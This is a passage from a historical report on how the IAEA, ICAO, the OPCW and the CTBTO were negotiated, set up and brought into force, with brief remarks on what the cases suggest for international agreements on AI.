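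India proposed the formula that replaced this. It divided the world into eight regions and, in each region that did not already have one of the world's five leading states, gave a seat to the most technically advanced state. The text did not name those states, although everyone knew which ones they were.

| Kind of seat | Number | Expected holders |
|---|---|---|
| The five most advanced in nuclear technology | 5 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada |
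| The most advanced in each remaining region | 5 | Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan, Australia |
| Other uranium producers | 2 | Belgium alternating with Portugal, Czechoslovakia with Poland |
| Supplier of technical assistance | 1 | Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden in turn |
| Elected by the General Conference | 10 | At least one from each region except North America |

Nine of the twelve sponsors could expect to sit on the Board for as long as they kept their technical lead, and the other three would serve every second year. India and Brazil gained places that the eight-nation draft had not offered them. The formula also dropped the requirement that a state contribute something to keep its seat. Denmark and Iran proposed an amendment to take contributions into account again, arguing that contributions were the whole point of the agency, but they later withdrew it.

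States outside the group of twelve got ten elected seats instead of six. At the conference they also won more authority for the General Conference, mainly through amendments by Indonesia and Pakistan. It could now discuss anything within the scope of the statute, decide matters that the Board referred to it, and approve or reject the Board's choice of director general. Members could also decide after five years whether to review the whole statute, including the composition of the Board, but when the time came they chose not to review it.

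### Promotion, control and India's objections

Molotov's earlier warning about plutonium troubled American officials as they prepared for the conference. The agency's main work would be to spread a technology that it was also supposed to keep out of weapons programmes. An official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which Fischer quotes, calls the two aims contradictory and adds that "the success of the one tended to hurt the cause of the other". *Inspectors for Peace* (Roehrlich, 2022) examines the same paradox over the agency's whole history.

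Nobody knew whether inspection would work. Scientists looked into adding radioactive tracers to nuclear fuel so that inspectors could follow it, but this proved impractical. A task force estimated that a single medium-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors. John Hall, who ran the commission's international division, asked whether the United States should give up Atoms for Peace. He concluded that it should not, because other suppliers would step in and worry less about bombs.

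Hall's argument was only partly convincing in 1956. The Soviet Union did supply reactors without inspection, but Bechhoefer and Stein noted that it had not yet offered dangerous quantities of material to countries it did not fully control. Fischer makes a stronger case for the policy. He argues that the technology was going to spread anyway, and that for several years only the American government showed any interest in leading an effort to control it.

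The Americans responded by proposing much more detailed safeguards than the eight-nation draft had. They based these on the terms of their own reactor agreements. The agency would be able to check the design of plants, demand records and reports, and approve the methods for reprocessing used fuel. States would have to deposit any plutonium they did not immediately need. Inspectors would have access "at all times to all places and data" they needed. If they found a violation, the Board would have to report it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly, and it could cut off assistance and ask for the material back. Bechhoefer and Stein called the inspection powers unprecedented, but the powers applied only to projects the agency assisted and arrangements states asked it to supervise.

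India, which expected to receive aid through the agency, had three objections. In one, it asked that each state negotiate its own safeguards with the agency, which could have been weaker than those in the statute. It did not get this, but the twelve inserted a phrase limiting the agency's rights "to the extent relevant to the project or arrangement", so a state that accepted one reactor through the agency would not have to open the rest of its nuclear programme to inspectors.

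India also wanted natural uranium exempted. It argued that countries with their own deposits would escape inspection while countries that had to import would not. It also had a practical interest, because it planned to use natural uranium in its CIRUS reactor. France, which resented American efforts to keep it from getting the bomb, supported India, but the exemption failed.

The third objection, to the rule on plutonium, almost prevented a unanimous vote in New York. Bhabha, India's delegate, complained that "23 gentlemen in Vienna" could dominate any state that accepted help. The Americans worried that, without the rule, governments would stockpile plutonium that had no peaceful use and could one day turn it into weapons. The French and Swiss delegations found a compromise that let a state keep, under continued inspection, as much plutonium as it needed for research or for reactors it already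 had or was building. The concession was narrow, because very little plutonium had a peaceful use at the time.

Safeguards took up about half of the conference's debates. The Soviet delegate said that the proposed inspections would infringe the recipients' sovereignty and that a promise and regular reports should be enough, but he still voted for the text. The Soviet Union could side with the developing countries without giving anything up, since it did not plan to ask for assistance and would not face inspection under either version.

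The most important change attracted little attention. Thailand, apparently at American prompting, proposed that states could ask the agency to apply safeguards to any of their own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought it naive to expect any government to volunteer. The conference accepted the clause, and it later became a legal basis for inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The clause allowed the agency to apply safeguards much more widely, without an amendment, once states were willing.

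### How close to the United Nations

Western governments wanted the agency to be largely independent of the UN. The General Assembly was increasingly occupied with colonialism and with South Africa's racial policies, and Belgium, Portugal, Britain, France and South Africa did not want those arguments in a technical body. They also feared that developing countries would vote themselves large amounts of aid. Developing countries wanted close ties to the Assembly, where their votes counted. So did Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN secretary-general. The Soviet Union would have preferred an agency responsible to the Security Council, where it had a veto.

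Each side got something. The agency reports to the General Assembly every year, while most UN agencies report to the less political Economic and Social Council. It must also notify the Security Council of any question within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The Soviet Union proposed this second rule, which preserved the veto over punishment that Baruch had tried to remove. The West kept what it cared about most, a separate budget and a Board that must consider UN resolutions but need not obey them. The UN gave the study of radiation's effects on health to a scientific committee of its own.

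The Soviet Union also won a concession on legal disputes. Under the eight-nation draft, any party could have taken a dispute about the statute to the International Court of Justice. The final text in effect requires both sides to consent.

### The Preparatory Commission and entry into force

The conference approved the statute unanimously on 23 October 1956, and 70 states signed it three days later. A Preparatory Commission began work the same day. It consisted of the twelve sponsors and six elected states: Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia, Japan, Pakistan and Peru. All six elected places went to Asia, Africa and Latin America as a concession to critics of the Board formula.

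Paul Jolles, a Swiss diplomat, ran the commission's staff, who worked late into the night seven days a week. They drafted rules of procedure, an agreement with the UN and another with Austria, which wanted the headquarters in Vienna as a mark of its new neutrality. The commission also chose the 13 unelected members of the first Board. It could copy other UN organizations for most of this, but it had no model for the agency's first programme. It settled on training, scientific exchange, advice on using radioactive materials in medicine and farming, and safety standards. It also recommended preparing to receive and store nuclear fuel and hiring inspectors. The regular budget for 1958 was just under $3.5 million, with a target of another $250,000 in voluntary contributions for fellowships.

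The twelve-nation text required 18 ratifications to enter into force, including three from among the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada, so no single government could block the agency. The four Western powers could start it without the Soviet Union and, on paper, Britain, France and Canada could have done so without the United States. Congress was also better prepared than it had been for the trade organization. The 1954 law that permitted reactor exports had already authorized the president to join an "international atomic pool", subject to approval by the Senate or by Congress as a whole.

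The statute entered into force on 29 July 1957, when 26 states had ratified it. Bechhoefer, quoted in the University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA*, said that the most significant feature of the negotiations "was that they succeeded".

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| First serious proposal | December 1953 |
| Agreed text | October 1956 |
| Entry into force | July 1957 |
| First operational act | First General Conference, October 1957; full technical assistance programme, 1959 |

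Many delegations had expected the first director general to be a scientist from a neutral country, but the United States insisted on Sterling Cole, a Republican congressman who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. The Soviet delegates recorded their disagreement but did not call for a vote. Apparently in return, a Czechoslovak ambassador became the first chairman of the Board.

### Few duties and an unused bank

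The statute is almost as long as the UN Charter, according to the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History*, but it required very little of members. They had to pay their share of the administrative budget and, according to Bechhoefer and Stein, share whatever information they judged would be helpful. No member had to accept inspection or safety standards unless it received assistance or asked for them. Exporters did not have to sell through the agency or attach its safeguards to their sales. This largely explains how 82 states agreed in five weeks, since the powers with the largest nuclear programmes had accepted no new limits on those programmes.

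The bank never opened. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the fissile isotope of uranium, and promised to match whatever others gave before July 1960. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kilograms and Britain 20. These pledges were too unequal to reduce the two superpowers' stockpiles by similar amounts, and enriched uranium soon became too plentiful for such deposits to restrain the arms race.

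The agency hardly served as a clearing house either. Many members of Congress preferred that the United States supply friendly countries directly, so that it could choose the recipients and keep material away from the Soviet Union and its allies. Buyers usually found it simpler to deal with the manufacturer. The agency's terms were also unattractive at first. Unless the Board decided otherwise, states offered their initial contributions for only a year, while American agreements generally guaranteed fuel for at least five years. Bechhoefer and Stein had warned before the agency opened that almost all worthwhile projects might go ahead outside it.

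The founders expected the IAEA's normal business to be "agency projects", in which it would arrange a reactor and its fuel and then inspect them. The agency approved many small projects but only two that supplied a complete power reactor, in Mexico and Yugoslavia. Both governments wanted political distance from the real supplier, and the agency's part was a formality. Many of the financial arrangements for buying and reselling nuclear goods also went unused. Technical assistance, which the statute does not mention by name, became one of the agency's main activities, and voluntary contributions paid for most of it.

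## The International Civil Aviation Organization, 1944–1947

Governments founded ICAO at a five-week conference in Chicago in 1944, twelve years before they approved the IAEA's statute. A provisional organization came into existence six months later, and the permanent one replaced it in April 1947. The United States and Britain, the two leading participants, each wanted a worldwide agreement on commercial air routes, but their terms were incompatible. The conference produced no such agreement, and the organization it founded sets technical standards instead.

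### A conference in wartime

Aviation already had a small international organization. In 1919, 26 countries met in Paris and drew up a convention that recognized each state's complete sovereignty over its airspace. They also created the International Commission for Air Navigation to discuss common rules. According to *International Civil Aviation*, a short history of air law, the United States and Russia stayed out. The American government made agreements with one country at a time, while Pan American Airways, the main American international airline, negotiated many of its own landing rights.

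By September 1944 the US government expected Germany's defeat. In its invitation to the conference, which ICAO has published, it argued that the liberation of Europe and Africa made it urgent to set up at least provisional air routes. President Roosevelt reminded the delegates that after the First World War it had taken years of discussion before airlines could fly the routes. Jeffrey Shane, a former US transport official, writes in The Air & Space Lawyer (2019) that many in Washington thought economic friction had helped to cause the war. Roosevelt's larger aim was an open market in air travel and an end to Pan American's near-monopoly on American international routes.

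An open market would also have favoured the United States, which had most of the transport aircraft. Britain had concentrated on fighters and bombers during the war, but many of the places where American airlines wanted to land were in the British Commonwealth, so neither country could build a world network alone.

The invitation listed what earlier talks between pairs of governments had settled. The governments largely agreed that operating and safety standards needed to be uniform, and most thought an international body would be useful, but they differed over how much power it should have on economic matters.

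Fifty-two governments took part, including the United States. ICAO's introduction to the proceedings gives 54 nations, evidently including the Danish and Thai ministers in Washington, whom the Americans invited in a personal capacity. Saudi Arabia and the Soviet Union did not come.

### Why the Soviet Union stayed away

The Soviet Union withdrew from the Chicago conference on 26 October 1944. Its official reason was the presence of Switzerland, Portugal and Spain, which it accused of years of hostility. TIME reported in November that six Soviet delegates had got as far as Winnipeg before turning back. Early that year American officials had themselves assumed that neutral governments would stay out, the British minister Lord Cranborne reported in *Cranborne to Commonwealth Government*. But the Soviet government did not raise its objection until 19 October, and it sent its delegates' travel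 dates on the 24th, two days before it withdrew.

*The Soviet Attitude in the Creation of the Postwar Aviation Order* (Takada, 2010) puts more weight on the Soviet policy of keeping foreign aircraft out. Even while it depended on American supplies, the Soviet Union picked up most of its American warplanes in Alaska and Iran and rarely let its allies use its bases. In August 1944 its negotiators proposed that American airlines fly only as far as Cairo on the route to Moscow, and that Soviet aircraft take over all international passengers at the border. Some diplomats at the time thought instead that the Soviets feared being outvoted, or wanted to avoid taking sides between the Americans and the British. Berle, the American official in charge of the negotiations, thought they might not be ready to play a large part in civil aviation.

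Later events support the airspace explanation. After Chicago, the United States spent more than two years seeking a reciprocal air agreement with the Soviet Union. The neutral countries were not an issue in those talks, but the talks still failed. The State Department's *Aide-Mémoire* (1948) described the Soviet government as still unwilling to join ICAO. ICAO could operate without the Soviet Union because airlines could connect most of the world without crossing Soviet territory.

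### Open competition or an authority to share out traffic

Governments brought four plans to Chicago, which differed mainly in what they would let the new organization decide.

| Plan | Role of the international organization |
|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | Own and operate the airlines on the main international routes |
| Britain | Allot routes, fix fares and set the number of flights, with wide discretion |
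| Canada | Decide the same matters, but under set formulas |
| United States | Set technical standards; only advise on economic matters |

The conference soon rejected the Australian and New Zealand plan. The British and American plans were harder to reconcile. An internal British report of 1941 had described the world's choice as "between Americanization and internationalization", and concluded that internationalization would serve British interests better. Britain proposed to match the number of flights on each route to the traffic, and to give each country a quota based on the volume of passengers and mail picked up there. The plan allowed some spare capacity so that an efficient airline could still win business from an inefficient one.

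Adolf Berle, an assistant secretary of state, led the American delegation. Berle's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1944) records a talk with Michael Wright of the British embassy 12 days before the conference. Wright saw a "head-on collision" between Britain's insistence on a powerful international body and America's refusal to accept one. Berle feared that a "fair" distribution of flights would take passengers away from the airlines they preferred. He was willing to consider an automatic rule that would let an airline add flights only after its planes had flown full for, say, 90 days. The international body would then collect traffic reports but make no decisions about who could fly. Berle also played down what he called "our transient monopoly of planes", since the United States had promised to make aircraft available to other countries.

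The delegates discussed traffic rights in terms of five "freedoms of the air":

1. flying over a country without landing;
2. landing to refuel or make repairs;
3. carrying passengers and goods from the airline's home country to another;
4. carrying them back;
5. picking up and setting down traffic at intermediate points on a longer route.

The dispute was mainly about the fifth freedom. An American airline flying from New York to Athens through London and Paris would also want to sell seats between London and Paris. Both governments accepted that British and French airlines needed a reasonable chance to compete for those passengers, but they could not agree on a formula for limiting the American flights.

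From 12 to 20 November the American, British and Canadian delegations negotiated almost continuously behind closed doors. They produced a partial draft that denied the organization power to allot routes and gave it only a limited role in fares, which groups of airlines would set. They had not settled the number of flights when the talks broke down. Roosevelt cabled Churchill that the British limits would "place a dead hand" on the great air routes. In a second message he warned that Congress, which was about to vote on lend-lease wartime aid, "will not be in a generous mood" without an aviation agreement. Churchill did not give way. He believed the delegations had made a deal on 17 November. In a telegram of 22 November, summarized by the Churchill Archives Centre (1944), he proposed that if the Americans could not confirm that deal, the conference should settle the points on which the delegations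 agreed and leave the rest for later.

### Traffic rights in separate agreements

The Americans then proposed to put the freedoms into side agreements, which each state could accept or ignore. One agreement covered the first two freedoms, and 36 states had accepted it by the middle of 1947. The other covered all five and never had more than 17 parties. On 25 July 1946 the United States gave notice that it was leaving the five-freedoms agreement, and on the same day the Senate approved ratification of the main convention. If the five freedoms had been part of the convention, the United States could not have withdrawn from them without leaving the convention too.

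Under the convention, a scheduled international airline may not fly over or into a country without that country's permission. Governments therefore had to negotiate commercial rights in pairs, and the conference gave them a standard form of agreement. The American Historical Association lists nine countries, among them Canada, Spain and Sweden, with which the United States had reached such agreements by the end of 1945. Agreement with Britain was harder to reach. In November 1945 Britain told the United States that it would limit the number of American flights and insist on approving their fares (Morgan, 1945, *Memorandum of Telephone Conversations*). The two governments settled the matter in Bermuda the next year. Britain accepted the fifth freedom, and the United States agreed that the airlines' own association would set fares, subject to approval by both governments. The Bermuda Agreement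 became the model for later American deals.

The new organization tried three more times over the next three years to reach a worldwide commercial agreement, and failed each time. Shane notes that agreements between pairs of countries are still the defining feature of international aviation.

### The provisional organization

The conference's planners thought ratification of the convention might take up to three years. The delegates therefore wrote a second, simpler treaty, the *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation*, which created the Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization (PICAO) as a "technical and advisory" body. The agreement needed acceptance by 26 states. A government could accept by notifying the United States, for example by confirming that it considered its delegate's signature binding. The agreement entered into force on 6 June 1945.

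Unlike the preparatory commission that later set up the IAEA, PICAO had its own members and assembly and did much of the permanent organization's work. Its mandate would end when the convention entered into force or a new conference made other arrangements, and after three years at the latest. The deadline gave governments a reason to ratify the convention, since PICAO might otherwise have lapsed in 1948.

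Every member had one vote in the assembly, which was to elect a council of up to 21 states. The council had to adequately represent the leading countries in air transport, the countries that provided the most facilities for air navigation, and regions that would otherwise have no seat. The conference elected the first council itself, the day before it closed, and left out India. Because of this, Britain might have had to withdraw its support for the whole settlement, and other Commonwealth countries might have followed. Norway offered India its seat, but Cuba gave up its own instead.

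According to ICAO's own history, the council began meeting in Montreal in June 1945, while *International Civil Aviation* says PICAO came into existence in August. PICAO held a conference in Dublin in March 1946 on services for North Atlantic routes, and its assembly first met that June.

PICAO's main product was a revised set of technical standards. Specialists at Chicago had drafted 188 pages on subjects such as airworthiness, air traffic control, communications and crew licensing. PICAO continued this work, and its members agreed to apply the recommendations "as rapidly as possible", so countries could start using common rules before the convention took effect. When it did, on 4 April 1947, ICAO took over PICAO's records and property and replaced the commission that the Paris conference had created in 1919.

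| Step | PICAO | ICAO |
|---|---|---|
| First serious proposal | September 1944, in the American invitation | March 1944, in a Canadian draft convention |
| Agreed text | December 1944 | December 1944 |
| Entry into force | June 1945 | April 1947 |
| First operational act | Council meetings, summer 1945 | Took over PICAO's work, April 1947 |

### Comply or notify

Under the Chicago Convention, the ICAO Council adopts standards and attaches them to the treaty as annexes. States do not have to ratify each standard, so the Council can update them as technology changes.

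Member states promise to make their rules as uniform as is practicable. A state may depart from a standard if it cannot comply or thinks it needs a different rule, but it must notify ICAO immediately. When the Council amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules to match has 60 days to give notice or say what it intends to do. The Council then informs all the other members. States cannot opt out over the high seas, where the rules made under the convention apply directly.

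The convention leaves much of the enforcement to other states. They must recognize a foreign pilot's licence or an aircraft's certificate of airworthiness only if the country that issued it applies requirements at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. If an aircraft or pilot falls short of a standard, the certificate or licence must list the shortcomings, and the aircraft or pilot needs permission from every country it enters. If a government ignores the standards, its airlines may therefore be unable to fly abroad. The Council's role in enforcement is mostly to report violations to the members and, if the state concerned does nothing, to the assembly. ICAO later added security rules and safety audits, and it now has 193 members and more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices.

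### Why agreement on standards came so quickly

American dominance of aviation does not fully explain the outcome. The United States called the conference, had most of the transport aircraft and could put pressure on Britain through wartime aid, but it failed to get the commercial agreement Roosevelt wanted most. Its strength was one of the reasons Britain wanted a regulator. The Americans were more successful at limiting the organization's powers. Berle announced on the second day that his government would not accept an economic authority, and the conference did not create one. The Australian delegate Hodgson reported that most of Berle's own delegation thought this was a mistake (*Hodgson to Evatt*, 1944).

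American membership helped give ICAO a wider reach than its predecessor, which the United States had never joined. Governments had shared an interest in safe flight since 1919, but that interest alone did not guarantee that the main aviation power would take part.

The shared interest does explain why the technical talks went so much better than the economic ones. A pilot who lands abroad has to understand the local signals, and every country with international flights gains when others use the same ones. But when countries negotiated over routes and passengers, one airline's gain could be another's loss. The same governments held both sets of talks in the same weeks under the same sponsor, so the subject matter is the most likely reason they produced detailed technical drafts but no formula for the fifth freedom.

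The narrow mandate kept the economic dispute from delaying the standards. In the 1948 trade charter, however, governments combined tariffs with investment, cartels and employment, and the proposed organization was never established. But only the Americans had wanted an aviation organization this limited, and even they had hoped to combine it with a worldwide agreement on routes. Roosevelt still believed the conference had failed when he died four months later.

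Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which treats ICAO as one possible model for setting AI standards, suggests that governments were more willing to make treaty commitments at the end of the war than they are today. The timing may have helped ICAO, but the plans for atomic control and for a trade organization failed in the same decade.

Some officials had expected ICAO to become stronger over time. *McVey to Bruce*, a wartime cable about Berle's views, suggested that an international authority might start with broad principles and gradually gain powers "in the light of experience". ICAO's technical rules did multiply. But governments did not agree to let an international body divide up the traffic, even after years of cooperation on safety and even though PICAO had explicit instructions to study the economic questions left over from Chicago.

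## The chemical weapons and nuclear test ban organizations

The IAEA's Preparatory Commission worked for nine months, and the provisional aviation body for less than two years. Weapons treaties with thorough inspection needed much longer preparation. The commission that set up the OPCW took more than four years, after governments had spent 24 years negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. Another commission has been preparing to set up the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) since 1996. It has built most of a worldwide monitoring network, but the treaty is still not in force.

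### Deadlock over inspection

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but states could still make and store them. In 1968 Sweden got chemical and biological weapons onto the agenda of the disarmament conference in Geneva. *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by India's chemical weapons authority (NACWC), points out that the United States and the Soviet Union chaired the conference jointly, so both must have agreed to discuss the subject.

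The UN secretary-general published an expert report on chemical and biological weapons in 1969, and the World Health Organization published another in 1970. Governments then agreed on a ban on biological weapons, which opened for signature in 1972. Ian Kenyon, a British negotiator in Geneva who later ran the OPCW's preparatory commission, attributes this quick agreement partly to the belief, since abandoned, that such a ban did not need elaborate verification (*Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century*, 2000). The treaty has no inspectorate. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of lessons for AI agreements, recounts that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite the ban until defectors exposed the programme.

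The expert reports did not help settle the main dispute about chemical weapons, which was over who could inspect whom. Between 1972 and 1978, delegations in Geneva submitted about 60 working papers, including draft treaties from the Soviet Union, Japan and Britain. Western governments demanded on-site inspections. The Soviet Union and its allies rejected them as a cover for spying, and the non-aligned countries proposed relying on declarations.

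The two superpowers also held private talks from 1976 to 1980. They never produced the joint draft they had promised, but they agreed on several parts of the eventual treaty, such as a ten-year period for destroying stockpiles and a technical secretariat. They also accepted that one state could request an inspection of another, as long as the inspected state could refuse.

### What ended the deadlock

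In March 1984 a report by the UN secretary-general confirmed the use of mustard gas and nerve agent in the Iran-Iraq war. The next month the US vice-president, George Bush, presented a full draft treaty in Geneva. It included "challenge inspections", which one state could demand at short notice on another's territory, but only at sites that a government owned or controlled. The Soviet state owned its chemical plants, while most American plants were private, so the draft would have opened far more of Soviet industry than of American.

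The Soviet Union dismissed the draft immediately, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). A Soviet text from 1984, republished by the Marxists Internet Archive, called it a ploy to rule out further progress. But the draft became the basis for the negotiations. Delegates put disputed passages of a "rolling text" in square brackets and removed the brackets as they reached agreement.

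The Soviet position had already begun to shift. In February 1984 the Soviet government agreed to let inspectors watch the destruction of stockpiles. On 6 August 1987 its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted mandatory challenge inspections with no right of refusal. Delegates from Geneva visited a Soviet chemical weapons base two months later.

By then the negotiators were realizing that challenge inspections also had to cover private factories, where a state could make chemical weapons just as well. The prospect of inspectors at any site worried American officials, who had other military secrets to protect, such as the new stealth aircraft. Britain carried out six trial challenge inspections at its own highly sensitive sites and in 1990 proposed rules for "managed access". In 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed further protections, which some delegates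 saw as a retreat from inspection "anytime, anywhere".

Those proposals became the basis for the final rules. An inspected state can cover equipment, log off computers and negotiate over which rooms the inspectors enter, but it cannot refuse the inspection. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours of the request, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote to go ahead.

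The negotiators also needed the chemical industry's cooperation. Its leaders had decided early on to support the treaty for the sake of their reputation. Their main concern was protecting commercial secrets. In February 1989 the United States held a trial inspection at a private chemical plant to find out whether inspectors could learn enough without disrupting production, and other countries ran their own trials. That September Australia hosted a conference of governments and companies in Canberra. The treaty limits routine inspections at less dangerous plants to two a year per site, and has a separate annex on confidentiality. The IAEA's inspections of nuclear plants were a useful precedent.

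Meanwhile, the superpowers negotiated over their own stockpiles, about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent in the Soviet Union and 29,000 in the United States. In September 1989 they agreed to exchange data and visit each other's facilities. In June 1990 they signed an agreement to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002. That agreement never took effect, but it committed both governments to inspection before the worldwide treaty did.

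The United States still wanted to keep a small stockpile in case some states with chemical weapons stayed out of the treaty, and France supported a similar reserve. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition troops faced an Iraqi army that had recently used chemical weapons. In May, less than three months after the war, Bush, by then president, committed the United States to destroying all its stocks within ten years of the treaty's entry into force. He also gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons and asked the conference to set a target date for finishing the treaty.

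In March 1992 the Australian foreign minister, Gareth Evans, presented a complete text with compromises on the open questions. The chairman of the talks, the German diplomat Adolf Ritter von Wagner, followed with his own in June, and the conference sent the final version to the UN on 3 September. One of the hardest questions was who would sit on the 41-member executive council. As on the IAEA's Board, some seats went to the states with the largest industry in each region. The Western group accepted the formula only after its members had agreed on who would hold its seats for the next 16 years.

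Of these developments, the Soviet change of 1987 probably mattered most, because it removed the objection that had blocked the talks since the early 1970s. Even so, the talks went on for another five years. The Gulf War helped with the remaining dispute over stockpiles, but by then the superpowers had already accepted inspection and industry had tried it out. Without that earlier work, negotiators would have found it much harder to turn the shock of the war into a treaty.

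### The preparatory commission in The Hague

In January 1993, at a three-day meeting in Paris, 130 states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention and passed a resolution creating the preparatory commission. All signatories belonged to it and shared its costs according to the UN's scale of contributions, adjusted for differences in membership. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *The preparatory commission*, compared the negotiators to architects and the commission to a "construction crew".

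The commission first met in The Hague on 8 February 1993. It held plenary sessions of about a week roughly every three months. Between sessions, government experts met to draft rules on everything from staff contracts to sample analysis. A provisional secretariat under Kenyon hired staff, bought equipment and prepared a laboratory.

The first inspectors' course began in January 1997 and was to last six months. When the treaty entered into force that April, 148 trainees were close to finishing, and the secretariat had filled 175 of its 229 other posts. But the OPCW could employ only citizens of states that had ratified the treaty, which was the main reason it could at first recruit only 115 of the trainees. Six senior staff members from Russia, Iran and Pakistan had to step down.

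The commission did less well with the rules. The Paris resolution had given it 23 agreements and guidelines to draft. According to *The CWC Paris Resolution* (Feakes and Kenyon, 2000), it settled ten of them. It also raised 46 further issues, of which states settled only two at the OPCW's first conference. One open question was how dilute a chemical had to be before a state no longer needed to declare it. Governments had also spent three years negotiating with the Netherlands over a headquarters, so the OPCW opened in temporary offices on two sites a kilometre apart.

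The new organization could still work. States began submitting declarations in May 1997, and the first inspections took place in June. Feakes and Kenyon found that some problems the commission had discussed for years without agreement became quite easy to settle once inspectors had practical experience, and that others didn't need to be settled. Kenyon was partly judging his own work, but the inspection record supports him. Within two years the OPCW had verified declarations of about 70,000 tonnes of chemical agent and witnessed the destruction of 2,371 tonnes.

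The commission expected the United States and Russia to inspect each other under their 1990 agreement, with the OPCW only checking the results. The agreement did not take effect, so the OPCW had too few inspectors. The organization has since grown to 193 members, which have given it the power to identify those who use chemical weapons. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023.

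### A deadline for the US Senate

The convention was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no earlier than two years after it opened for signature. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify on 31 October 1996, which set the date at 29 April 1997. The United States and Russia, which together owned most of the world's chemical weapons, had not ratified when Hungary did.

President Clinton had sent the treaty to the Senate in November 1993. The Senate was due to vote in September 1996, but the administration withdrew the treaty when it became clear that fewer than the necessary two-thirds of senators would support it. After Hungary's ratification, further delay would mean that the OPCW started without an American on its council or among its inspectors. The treaty would also restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out. American chemical companies,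 which could have lost exports, lobbied for approval.

The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997) reported. The United States completed ratification the next day, four days before the deadline. Senators had other reasons for their votes, but the timing strongly suggests that the deadline forced a decision. Russia, Iran and Pakistan missed the deadline but ratified before the end of November.

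The deadline got the United States to join the treaty but did not ensure that it would comply on time. Congress was so slow to pass the law on industry declarations that OPCW inspectors could not visit any civilian chemical plants in the United States for the first three years. European and Asian companies complained that inspectors were visiting them repeatedly before visiting any of their American competitors.

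### A test ban that depends on 44 states

A 1963 treaty had banned nuclear tests except those underground. Formal talks on a complete ban began in Geneva in 1994, in the same conference that had negotiated the chemical weapons treaty. India, which had first called for a halt to testing in 1954, came to oppose the new text. It objected that the nuclear powers had not committed to a timetable for disarmament, and it also objected to the rule that the treaty could not take effect without India.

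The conference worked by consensus, so India could block the text, and the negotiations ended in August 1996 without agreement. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September. *30 years later* (2026), a blog post by International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, calls this an unusual end to a disarmament negotiation. The vote bypassed India's objection only temporarily, because the text still gave India a veto over entry into force.

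The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. By July 2026, 179 states had ratified, most recently Tonga, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). But nine of the 44 are not among them. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested them six times between 2006 and 2017.

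The number of missing states rose in November 2023, when Russia withdrew its 2000 ratification but remained a signatory. President Putin said that Russia should have the same position as the United States, where the Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999. In late 2025, both countries threatened to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

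### Any 65 states or 44 named ones

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear test ban |
|---|---|---|
| First serious proposal | 1972, in a Soviet draft treaty | 1954, in India's call for a halt to tests |
| Agreed text | September 1992 | September 1996 |
| Ratifications required | Any 65 | All 44 states on a list |
| Entry into force | April 1997 | Not yet |
| First operational act | Inspections, June 1997 | None by the organization itself; its preparatory commission's staff started work in March 1997 |

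Kenyon explains that the negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty added the two-year minimum to give the preparatory commission time to finish its work. They probably chose a fairly high number of ratifications so that many states would share the cost and the burden of inspection. Because the treaty didn't require any particular state to ratify, the OPCW risked having to start without the countries that owned most of the weapons, and it did start without Russia.

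The test ban negotiators were more worried about which states might stay out. Russia, China and Britain did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. Naming only those three would have been awkward, so the negotiators used a technical criterion and listed the states that took part in the conference's 1996 session and had nuclear power or research reactors according to the IAEA. This brought in all the countries of concern, along with states such as Peru and Bangladesh that nobody suspected of planning a test.

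The longer list reassured the nuclear powers that they would not be bound before their rivals, but it also removed the pressure of a deadline. A government that delayed ratifying the chemical weapons treaty risked losing its place in a working organization. Under the test ban treaty, each of the nine can wait for the others without losing a seat. The US Senate faced no such deadline when it rejected the test ban in 1999. Senators also doubted that the treaty was verifiable and that the American arsenal would stay reliable without tests, so the lack of a deadline alone does not explain the vote.

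The negotiators planned for delay. If the treaty was not in force after three years, the states that had ratified it could hold conferences on how to speed up ratification. Those states held the 14th conference in 2025. The conferences can urge the remaining states to ratify, but they cannot shorten the list of states that must ratify before the treaty takes effect.

### What a provisional organization can do

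The signatories set up the test ban's preparatory commission in November 1996. It uses the name CTBTO, although the organization will not legally exist until the treaty enters into force. The treaty requires its monitoring system to be ready on that day, so the commission had to build the system in advance.

The network's seismic stations detect vibrations in the ground, its hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and its infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Its radionuclide stations detect radioactive particles and gases. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which analyses them and passes the raw data and the results to the signatories. Each government then judges for itself whether a test has taken place.

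| | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Certified stations and laboratories | 309 of 337 planned |
| Staff | 325 at the end of 2025 |
| Budget for 2026 | $80.6 million plus €58.7 million |
| Signatories | 187 |
| Ratifications | 179 |
| Required ratifications still missing | 9 of 44 |

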